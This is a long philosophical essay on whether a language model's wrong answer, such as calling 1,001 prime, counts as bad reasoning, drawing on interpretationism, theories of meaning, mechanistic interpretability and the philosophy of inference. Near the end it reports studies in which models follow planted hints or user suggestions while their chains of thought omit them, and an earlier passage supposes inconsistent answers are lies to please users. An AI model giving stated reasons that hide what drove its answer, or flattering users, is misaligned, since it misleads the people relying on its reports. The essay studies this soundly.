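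Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about failure. They argue that it is a fallacy to infer from poor performance that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and it would be unfair for aliens with perfect recall to call us mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. So one bad answer about 1,001 shows very little. But they also cite Davidson's claim that error requires widespread success, and if he is right, enough failure would be evidence that there is no mind.

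In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) start from existing theories and ask whether models meet their conditions. Interpretationists require that a system's actions would promote its goals if its beliefs were true. The best evidence they find comes from agents that write software, which divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes the code is broken and wants to fix it.

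On the other hand, the user supplies the agent's goals, and each session starts from nothing. The most serious problem is that slight changes in wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to find one set of goals that explains it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there may be a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, with the inconsistent answers being lies. They think the question is still open.

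If the second reply is right, the system may not have made a mistake about 1,001. It could say "Yes" because users like short, confident answers, without believing that 1,001 is prime. An interpreter can always explain an answer by attributing different beliefs along with different desires, until further behaviour rules that explanation out. For example, she might ask the system to write a program that needs a prime number near a thousand and see whether it uses 1,001.

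### Thermostats and lookup tables

A common objection to interpretationism is that it counts too many things as having beliefs. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted this as a limiting case, but we can predict the thermostat just as easily from its wiring diagram, so we gain nothing by talking about beliefs. If engineers made it do more, such as track fuel prices and learn when the residents come home, the diagram would become unmanageable, while the description in terms of beliefs would stay short. Dennett saw no sharp point at which belief begins, which is a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer, though a language model with billions of parameters is clearly far more complex than the thermostat.

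In 1981, Ned Block raised a deeper objection. He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine looks up one that begins the way yours has and prints the next line. We could interpret the machine as easily as we interpret a person, yet Block thought that all the intelligence in it belonged to the programmers.

Nobody could build this machine. If only ten words made sense at each point, a conversation of 100 words could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that language models aren't lookup tables, since they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to a claim about what belief *is*. Some philosophers would accept the consequence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness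 and Cognition*, argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

Cappelen and Dever say that the example doesn't undermine their argument, because they are arguing from evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent shouldn't make us less sure that he did it. This reply works when the alternative explanation is far-fetched, but with language models it often isn't, because memorised passages and shortcuts can also produce right answers.

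If the machine printed the 1,001 reply from the table, it would be false that it stopped checking too early, because it never checked anything, though the programmer who wrote the line may have stopped too early. "It stopped checking" is a claim about how the answer was produced, and no amount of successful prediction can make it true. So interpretationism seems more plausible for "it believes that 1,001 is prime" than for "it believes this because three divisions failed".

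### Interpreting the character

When an actor playing a careless schoolboy says that 1,001 is prime, the boy is wrong but the actor isn't. Much of a language model's output may similarly come from playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) grants that the intentional stance is often useful for models. But what models seem to believe changes easily with context, and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

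*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier answers. This suggests that the model never selected an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

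We can stop a play and ask an actor what he believes. If we tell a model to drop its character, we may get another character, the helpful assistant. An interpretationist could reply that the character is then the believer, since the pattern is in what the character says. Or she could interpret the model as a whole. Suppose we ask a model whether 1001 is prime, and it says "Yes" when told to answer as a schoolboy and "No, it is 7 × 11 × 13" when told to answer as a mathematician. The simplest interpretation is that it has the factors available and suits its answer to the part, so the "Yes" is no more a mistake than an actor's line is. A model that says "Yes" when asked plainly and "No" as the mathematician is harder to interpret. We could say that it knows better and fails to use what it knows, or that it has two characters with different beliefs, and it isn't obvious that any further question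 would settle which description is right.

### Davidson's further conditions

Davidson himself thought that having beliefs takes more than behaving predictably. He argued that a believer must understand that a belief can be false, and that we learn this by comparing our views with other people's. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can therefore have beliefs. He also required that speakers share a world. When a child learns the word "table", she and her teacher react to the same table and to each other's reactions, which is why the word refers to the table rather than, say, the light reaching her eyes. In an essay on Turing's test (1990), he objected that typed answers alone can't show that a machine means anything, because the questioner can't see how the machine's words relate to things.

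Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some models now control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter on request. They also see no reason why a person whose whole life took place in text couldn't have beliefs, although we may be picturing someone who learned to talk outside that life. A programmer and a coding agent who respond to the same failed test, and to each other's suggestions about it, come fairly close to what Davidson described. Numbers are a special case because nobody can point at 1,001, but a user and a system can both divide it by 7 and compare results.

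### If the outputs mean nothing

All this assumes that there are words to interpret. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue first that what someone's words mean on an occasion depends on her intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Even if everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, what she said is false, because she meant the animal. They extend this from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of characters could belong to countless possible languages, and the speaker settles which one she is using.

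Their second premise is that language models have no such intentions, not even implicit ones that a speaker couldn't put into words. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, and they argue that nothing in training connects tokens with what English speakers use the words for. They conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning.

People clearly learn things from chatbots, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how. The user pretends that a competent English speaker produced the text and gives it what they call an ersatz meaning. For example, she might ask whether any mammals can fly and read "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". No fact settles what "bat" means in that answer, but she takes it to mean the animal because only that reading answers her question and she stands to learn more from it. There is no speaker's meaning for her to get right, so she may as well choose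 the most useful reading.

On this account, the reply about 1,001 contains no false claim until someone reads it. The hardware might have failed, or the output might score badly against the training target, but the system has not said anything untrue or argued badly. The user gives "prime" its arithmetical meaning because she asked about a number, and if she believes the result, the false belief is hers. A more charitable reader could take "prime" to mean "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", which would make the output true. Davidson would reject this reading if the system used "prime" correctly everywhere else. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the only reason to reject it is that it would be no use to her.

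The second premise is the weaker one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to the animal or the cricket bat, but this is true only of the list of numbers with which the model first represents the word. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates those numbers using the words before it, so "bat" can end up with a different representation after a question about mammals than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that these later representations are open to many interpretations. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, and people have them. An interpretationist would go further and say that having an intention just is behaving in ways that the intention best explains, so a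 description of the machinery can't rule it out.

Others try to explain reference without appealing to the speaker's intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Her word refers to him because she picked it up from people who used it that way, and a model picks up its words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when he uses it.

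They also offer a thought experiment against the idea that models are sensitive to meaning. In it, a community writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters, so the meanings of the words seem to have made no difference to it. This is persuasive for a word like "bat" but less so for arithmetic, where the texts would have to include all our multiplications. If the community's word for 1,001 fits every sum and product that ours does, it is hard to see what else it could mean.

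## Whether a complete causal account excludes rational assessment

Even if the words mean what they seem to mean, and "1,001 is prime" is a false claim about a number, many people would still refuse to call it bad reasoning, because they think we already know why the words appeared. The model calculated its probabilities by multiplying and adding numbers. Even the random draw that picked "Yes" usually comes from an arithmetical procedure, which repeats itself exactly when given the same starting number. Given the parameters, the question and that starting number, an engineer could in principle work out the whole reply with pencil and paper, without needing to think about primes.

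As an argument, this comes to:

1. Computation over learned parameters fully explains every output of a trained system.
2. If a process like that fully explains an output, the output can't be a case of good or bad reasoning.
3. So no output of a trained system is a case of good or bad reasoning.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closely related argument that an objective as simple as predicting the next token rules out anything as complex as cognition. It is hard to dispute that the objective is simple, but much less certain that a simple objective rules out cognition.

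### The same argument about people

If the brain is a physical organ, then the firing of neurons explains why a student's mouth produces the words "Yes, it's prime". A physiologist who knew enough could trace the whole sequence without thinking about primes either. By the second premise, neither the student nor anyone else has reasoned badly. A defender of the premise could accept this, but then he can hardly claim that his argument gives us a good reason to agree with him. He could deny that physical processes fully explain what people say, but that is a large claim about physiology. Or he could look for something that makes computation different from the firing of neurons, but then his argument would depend on that difference rather than on the completeness of the explanation.

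A more careful version of the argument is that causes compete. If the student's neurons are enough to produce her words, her belief that three tests suffice plays no part in causing them, unless the words have two sufficient causes. Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street point out in a footnote to *Deflating Deflationism* that many philosophers would sooner accept two sufficient causes than give up the idea that wanting something makes people reach for it. They quote Jerry Fodor, who thought that if this idea were false it would be "the end of the world". The difficulty is real, but it applies to minds in general, and whatever solves it for the student may also solve it for a machine, if the machine has beliefs.

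All four accounts of rational assessment reject the second premise. McDowell holds that a complete account in terms of laws would leave out beliefs even where they exist, so their absence from it doesn't show that there are none. For Brandom, the student is answerable because of how people treat one another. A chemist could describe a banknote's paper and ink completely without learning whether shops must accept it, and examining a model's parameters similarly would not reveal its standing in a conversation. The functional account needs causal explanation, because a state's function depends on which of its effects training favoured. An interpretationist sees no conflict between predicting a system's behaviour from its circuits and predicting it from its beliefs.

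This reply removes an obstacle to judging trained systems rational or mistaken, but it doesn't show that they can be judged that way. Physics fully explains why a thermostat switches the heating on, and it might also fully explain a student's answer, but that doesn't make the thermostat a thinker. Anyone who wants to count a trained system as a thinker has to show that it has whatever the student has and the thermostat lacks.

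### Two ways to debunk a mind

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two strategies for undercutting the impression that language models have minds.

The robustness strategy starts from failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorised his questions. Critics suspect the same of language models that fail when a problem is changed slightly. But a failure can have other explanations. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", perhaps because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to its letters. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Isolated failures should therefore lower our confidence in a model only somewhat,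 though a catastrophic enough pattern of them could be strong evidence against it.

The etiological strategy appeals to causes, either in training or in the production of a particular output. In one version, the causal explanation is supposed to make beliefs superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the causal explanation competes with the one that cites beliefs and is better than it. Often the two don't compete. For example, completing "2 + 2 =" is both a next-token prediction problem and an arithmetic problem. The causal explanation is also simpler but not clearly better. "It was predicting the next token" explains the answer "Yes" about 1,001, but it would have explained "No" equally well. Similarly, we could explain everything people do as matter in motion, but we couldn't predict anything from that explanation.

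The other form of the strategy is to argue that a model has the wrong kind of history to have a mind. Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model can't have communicative intentions because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent what people think, especially when developers fine-tune it on estimates of what people prefer. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence which histories a mind requires.

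They concede that training text full of people describing their feelings plausibly explains why a model can report conscious experience without having any. The same explanation might apply to reasoning, since the text is also full of arguments. One answer is that a model can produce reports of pain just by copying them, but solving problems that nobody has written about takes more than copying arguments. Whether that answer helps depends on what the model is doing when it solves such a problem.

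Their conclusion is also limited. They defend attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, but only in an undemanding sense of these terms. They place rational deliberation, along with consciousness and moral agency, among the states that may require a much more integrated mind. On their view, then, a system might believe that 1,001 is prime without having deliberated about it, well or badly.

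### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system can't have a capacity because it only does certain calculations. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. In both cases, the question is what the parts can do when organised in the right way.

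A low-level description of a system can support the conclusion that it lacks a capacity if there is evidence that no system of that description could have it. For example, Kripke points out that a machine with a fixed amount of storage can't multiply. Nobody has given a comparable proof that next-token prediction excludes reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the phrase "just next-token predictors" accurate as a description of the mechanism but misleading as a complete account. Once developers connect a model to tools and feed the results back to it, predicting tokens can amount to choosing actions.

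The charge of fallacy is strongest against descriptions that fit every output equally well. It is weaker against a detailed account of one particular process, which may be very informative and may compete with an explanation in terms of reasons.

### The case that it is only association

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. In their account, models learn which words go together in the many explanations people have written, and the results look like inferences.

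Floridi and colleagues think that models generate hypotheses but don't test them. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then chooses the battery "based on your description". They regard this last step as a conversational habit picked up from the training text. The phrase supports their case even better than they say, because the user hasn't described anything except the cold. In another example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped it, and it prefers the first explanation. If he actually fainted, nothing in the process would reveal this.

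They invented both exchanges, so the examples illustrate the view without supporting it. Their evidence is that models make mistakes when someone alters a familiar puzzle, contradict themselves in different contexts and accept fallacious arguments. This is the robustness strategy again, and some of the evidence comes from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. They also consider models that produce hidden reasoning before answering, and reply that the hidden text in GPT-5.1 still comes from completing tokens. That is true, but Millière and Buckner's question still applies, because completing tokens might be how the system weighs hypotheses.

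Floridi and colleagues concede that a model can learn from text that fire causes smoke and use this to answer questions about causes. This makes it harder to say what "association" excludes. Suppose the driver adds that the headlights are bright and the starter motor is turning the engine briskly. A mechanic would stop blaming the battery. If the model also stops giving the battery as the cause, it may have inferred something from the headlights, or it may just have learned that the battery is seldom at fault in texts that mention bright headlights. The answer would be the same either way, so we would have to look inside the model to tell which had happened.

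### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave an almost complete causal account of a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network was a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 56 comes after 55. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

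The model soon got the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

What the network had learned was to place the numbers round a circle, like a clock with 113 hours. One step on this clock is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, which puts 55 at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2. Turning through both angles makes 401.4 degrees. That is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, where 13 lies, so the circle takes care of subtracting 113. The network represents directions by their sines and cosines and combines them by a formula from school trigonometry, together with the matching one for sines:

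cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle of one step. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other.

One circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. The network used five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as long as the basic step. On the first circle, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 for our sum, because 21 is eight steps from 13 and eight steps of that length are almost exactly a full turn. But if all five circles count equally, the right answer, 13, scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

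The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they deleted the five circles, but slightly better than the full network when they deleted everything else.

They also tracked how the method changed during training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, its answers to those sums stayed just as accurate, but deleting the circles damaged them more and more, which showed that they increasingly depended on the circles. The memorised material then faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped only at this stage. The cause was apparently weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, since the circles needed less weight than the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something like it, the networks never switched methods.

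### Whether computing is more rational than memorising

If 55 + 71 was among the training sums, the network could give 13 at two stages of training, but from quite different causes. Its answer has a complete causal explanation at both stages, and we can tell the two cases apart by comparing those explanations. So processes are not all equivalent just because each has a complete causal explanation.

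The later method differs from memorisation in more than reliability and generality, although it does work for nearly 9,000 sums outside the training set. A network trained on all 12,769 sums could memorise them and also be right every time, but its answers would depend on the numbers in a different way. Someone could corrupt its stored answer to 55 + 71 without changing its answer to 54 + 72, whereas damage to one of the circles used by the later method affects sums of every kind.

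Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think this difference should be called "principled understanding", since the network has replaced separate facts with one principle that connects them. They argue that this meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding an explanation: the trigonometry is true, it unifies many cases, and it lets the network handle new ones correctly. They even find something like justification, because the method has wide scope and weight decay favours simplicity.

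A wooden wheel with 113 teeth seems to meet most of these conditions. Turning it by 55 teeth and then by 71 brings it to 13. It handles every sum with one mechanism, and it works because of facts about circles, yet nobody thinks a wheel understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a carpenter designed the wheel, while the network acquired its method from examples. That difference makes the result much more impressive. But the pressure towards simplicity came from the training program, and once training is over, the network computes with its circles much as the wheel does. Computing an answer doesn't seem to be enough for reasoning one's way to it.

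Working out an answer isn't necessary for being rational about it either. A woman who knows by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 is no less rational than someone who counts out seven rows of eight coins. She has good grounds for trusting her memory, and if several careful counts came to 54, she would begin to doubt it. Neither the memorising network nor the network with the circles has anything that could function as this kind of doubt. The two networks differ in more than reliability, but the difference isn't enough to make one rational and the other arational.

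### What researchers have found in larger models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and covered a single circuit in a tiny network. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues later found, in 2024, that language models also represent numbers by periodic functions. Some components use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer, and others use fast waves to work out remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, which plays a causal role in addition. These findings count against the idea that models do arithmetic just by recalling which digits usually follow which. They don't refute what Floridi and colleagues say about cars and coffee, since nobody has shown that models diagnose a flat battery by a similarly orderly process.

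The task alone doesn't determine which method a network learns. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks can learn modular addition by at least two algorithms, known as "clock" and "pizza", and that one network can run several in parallel. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models that learn addition from scratch, the outcome depends on how numbers are split into tokens and sometimes on the training algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Meta's Llama models handle hours, months and weekdays with ordinary base-10 addition, although counting around a short cycle, as on a clock face, would seem to suit them better.

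The structure researchers find in a network also depends on how they analyse it. When they analysed networks that had learned to multiply modulo 113, the results seemed disordered, and some concluded that multiplication uses a less intelligible algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had been using a tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸ (modulo 113), so their product is 3¹², which is 2. Described in terms of these exponents, the network is adding on circles again. So if researchers look for an orderly method and don't find one, they may be using the wrong description.

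Causal accounts can explain wrong answers as well. *Close enough?* describes work by Wen and colleagues on why models get long sums wrong by one. Noise pushes the internal signal for a carry across the boundary between two digits. This looks more like a slip than a bad argument. If a student who understood carrying wrote a 7 for an 8 at the end of a long sum, we would call her careless but wouldn't question her grasp of addition. The reply about 1,001 could be such a slip, or it could come from a procedure that never tests divisibility by 7. Only evidence about the mechanism would show which.

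### From dependence to reasons

The most direct way to find out what an output depends on is to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Placing a disc in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square, but researchers found the state of the board represented in the model's activations. When they flipped a disc in this representation, the model produced moves that were legal only in the altered position, so its moves depended on the representation. This dependence seemed to weaken near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts then work well enough.

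A researcher could try the same with primes. She might find that the reply "Yes" depends on whether 2, 3 and 5 divide the number, but not on whether 7 does. "It stopped checking too early" would then describe the process well, at least in what it says about stopping. She could also look inside a system that gives way when a user objects, to see whether it is responding to the multiplication or only to the disagreement. People have argued about such questions for years using only conversations as evidence.

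However, where the wooden wheel stops also depends on whether someone turned it by 55 teeth or 54, and 55 isn't the wheel's reason for stopping there. Some of the difference between the wheel and a reasoner may show up in the mechanism. If a system has found that 7 divides 1,001, the same internal state might also affect its other answers about the number, how confident it sounds and what it does when it needs a prime. The wheel has no such connections. An interpretationist would probably think that enough of them make the system a reasoner, and someone who relies on function would also want to know which of their effects led training to favour them. Brandom would answer that no number of connections makes a system answerable to anyone. McDowell would want to know whether the system takes the factor 7 as showing that 1,001 isn't prime, which a list of what its answer depends on wouldn't show,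 however long it was.

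## Whether the reasons a system states are the reasons for its answer

Suppose two students have each divided 1,009 by all eleven primes up to its square root and found a remainder every time. Both correctly believe that 1,009 is prime. The first believes it because of the divisions, but the second has forgotten what the divisions were for and believes it because she thinks numbers ending in 9 look prime. They have the same belief and evidence, but only the first has reasoned well. The second would probably also say that 1,029 is prime, although it is 3 × 343.

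In philosophy, "basing" is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. In an example from Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be*, Tom sees spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die, because he thinks a demon marks the doomed with spots. The spots happen to be a sign of advanced disease, so Tom's conclusion is true and his evidence is good. His belief still isn't justified, because he has no good grounds for treating the spots as a sign of death.

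To judge how someone reasoned, we have to know what they based their conclusion on. The system's reply about 1,001 seems to include this information: "It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." If the three failed divisions led to the "Yes", the system may have reasoned hastily. If the system reached its answer some other way, finding the flaw in this argument won't show us how it went wrong.

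"Yes" comes first, and each word a model produces depends only on the text before it, so the sentence about 2, 3 and 5 can't have produced the "Yes". Some internal process may have checked those divisors before the first word appeared. Or the "Yes" may have had another source, and the model added the justification because people usually give one after such an answer. A chain of thought is different because it comes before the answer and is part of the input to it. But the answer might not depend on the chain, and even if it does, that may not make the chain the system's reasoning.

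### The taking condition and the tortoise

Paul Boghossian (2014) holds that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. One of his examples is a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he isn't inferring anything. According to Boghossian, this is because he doesn't take his having fun to show that the world is full of suffering.

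The condition also seems to explain why we criticise people for bad inferences. Valaris notes that we call a bad reasoner hasty or biased, whereas misreading a facial expression is more like falling for an optical illusion. Inferring expresses the thinker's own view of her evidence. We would want to call the reply about 1,001 hasty, but on this account we first need to know whether the system had any such view.

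It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief, it leads to the regress in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. To persuade him, Achilles adds a premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but then asks for a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps.

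On this view, a student who takes three failed divisions to show that 1,001 is prime would also believe that a number of this size is prime if it passes those three tests. But that belief is another premise, and she would then have to take all the premises together to support her conclusion.

Developers could train a model to add, after every step in its chain of thought, that the step supports the next one. But each addition would only be another line of text, and the model would still have to get from the lines to the answer. Taking one step to support the next therefore can't consist in writing "so" or "this shows that".

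Boghossian later proposed that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that the premises support the conclusion, which needs no justification of its own. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a further regress that Boghossian had noticed. The thinker has to combine her intuition that P supports Q with her belief that P, and getting from there to Q looks like another inference. Boghossian answers that a tennis player can intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and act on that intention without inferring anything. Smithies thinks the player does make an inference, but too quickly for it to be conscious.

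Valaris has a different objection to intuitions. It does seem to Tom that the spots are a sign of death, and they are. So if taking were just a matter of how things seem, nothing would be wrong with his inference.

Shea argues in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that an epistemic feeling lets a thinker appreciate that a conclusion follows. This feeling is a way of monitoring her own thinking that doesn't require beliefs about it. One can at least look for something that does a similar job in a machine. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal states whether an intermediate answer in its chain of thought was correct. But the model often kept checking answers that were already correct, so the signal seems to have guided it less than a feeling of confidence would guide a person.

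### Inference without taking

Smithies would drop the condition altogether. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" has inferred who is there, though she has no concept of one thing supporting another. An adult can go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride and wake up knowing that he will. Smithies thinks inference requires only that a person's representation of the conclusion depends causally, in the right way, on their representations of the premises.

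He doesn't say what the right kind is, and doubts that anyone can define it in simpler terms. He thinks the taking condition doesn't help, because even if the depressive took his having fun to show that the world is full of suffering, that thought might lead him to the conclusion by mere association. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, warns that without the condition, inference may become something that merely happens to people, when it feels like something they do and can take responsibility for. Smithies replies that we also hold people responsible for beliefs they form automatically by looking.

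If Smithies is right, a system could reason without writing anything down, and a chain of thought that leaves out the real premises doesn't show that there were none. But the representations have to belong to the system as a whole, not just to a part of it. For people, Smithies tentatively suggests that this requires contents accessible to consciousness. If machines must meet the same requirement, a system that isn't conscious infers nothing, however coherent its steps are. An alternative requirement, which researchers can test, is that the system be able to use the contents widely, for instance in its reports and later answers.

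Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a more mechanical account in *Inferential Transitions*. They say that a mind makes a "bare inferential transition" when a built-in logical rule takes it from one thought to another because of the thoughts' structure. The rule that leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" would also lead from "this is a red door" to "this is a door". A bare inferential transition can occur even if the thinker is unaware of the rule or the rule is a bad one.

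In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it consciously. This made it easier for them to process q. Seeing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had brought both to mind. If the effect came from mere association, one would expect it to work in both directions.

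This account has an odd result for the 1,001 reply. Suppose training has built in a routine that goes straight from "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" to "prime". That isn't a logical rule, because it applies only to these particular contents, so the system hasn't made an inference, not even a bad one. If the system instead represents the claim that every number passing the three tests is prime, and applies a general rule to it, then it has made a valid inference from a false premise. The reply could be worded the same way in both cases.

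Some evidence suggests that networks can learn general rules. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to trace variables through short programs, as when a equals b and b equals 4. The transformer learned a mechanism that didn't depend on the particular variables or values. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but the models' knowledge of the world sometimes overrode it. Similarly, people more readily accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion.

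Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, base a test on the difference between inference and association. Reasons can change an inference, but an association changes only through conditioning, when the two things stop occurring together or one of them acquires an opposite value. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will still feel sick at the smell even after learning that poison caused the illness. Gottlieb and colleagues regard further training on text, and training on human ratings, as these two kinds of conditioning.

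Conversation is the remaining possibility, since telling a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas does give it a reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. But a reason is a thinker's own only if she believes it. Gottlieb and colleagues think a model's beliefs would have to be in its parameters, which don't change while people chat with it. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate, and are arational.

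The step about parameters is the doubtful one. A man whose amnesia stops him forming lasting memories can still withdraw the claim that 1,001 is prime when someone shows him that 7 divides it, and he withdraws it for that reason. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, so they need to explain why a model's temporary internal states can't contain a premise.

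Melis explains that psychologists who study animals also treat gradual improvement as a mark of association and success at the first attempt as a mark of inference. When apes see that one of two cups is empty, many immediately choose the other. A model that works out the rule y = 2x + 1 from three examples in a prompt looks more like the apes, and Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this kind of learning doesn't look much like association.

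Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference* takes an example from Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 psychology study of hiring. Participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated, and tended to give more weight to whichever quality the man had. A participant who says the job needs someone streetwise may be sincere, but we would still criticise how he reached his decision, even though he neither knew nor chose what influenced him.

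If that is right, we can still criticize a system whose chain of thought is inaccurate. We would assess the process that actually produced its answer, as we do with the participant. But Siegel is concerned with inferences that reflect well or badly on a subject, and an AI system, unlike the participant, may not be one.

### Planted hints and edited chains

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They have mostly studied faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs, with little attempt to define reasoning, according to the abstract of *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. Philosophers look for an internal connection, in which a thinker draws her conclusion because of how she construes her evidence. The speaker thinks that philosophers risk asking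 too much, but that engineers have practical reasons to consider the philosophers' richer notion of reasoning when they design systems that judge how far to trust themselves.

Behavioural experiments can show what an answer depends on. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. In another version, the user suggested an answer. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the answer.

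In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with one of six kinds of hint. In one kind, the user said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and in another the answer appeared in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that acknowledged it.

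Suppose a system answers "No" to the question about 1,001, but answers "Yes" and mentions the three divisions when the user adds "I think it is". Its stated reason for "Yes" leaves out the user's remark, which changed the answer. But the divisions might still have played a part. A student who sees her teacher nod may stop after three tests because of the nod, and still rely on those tests for her answer.

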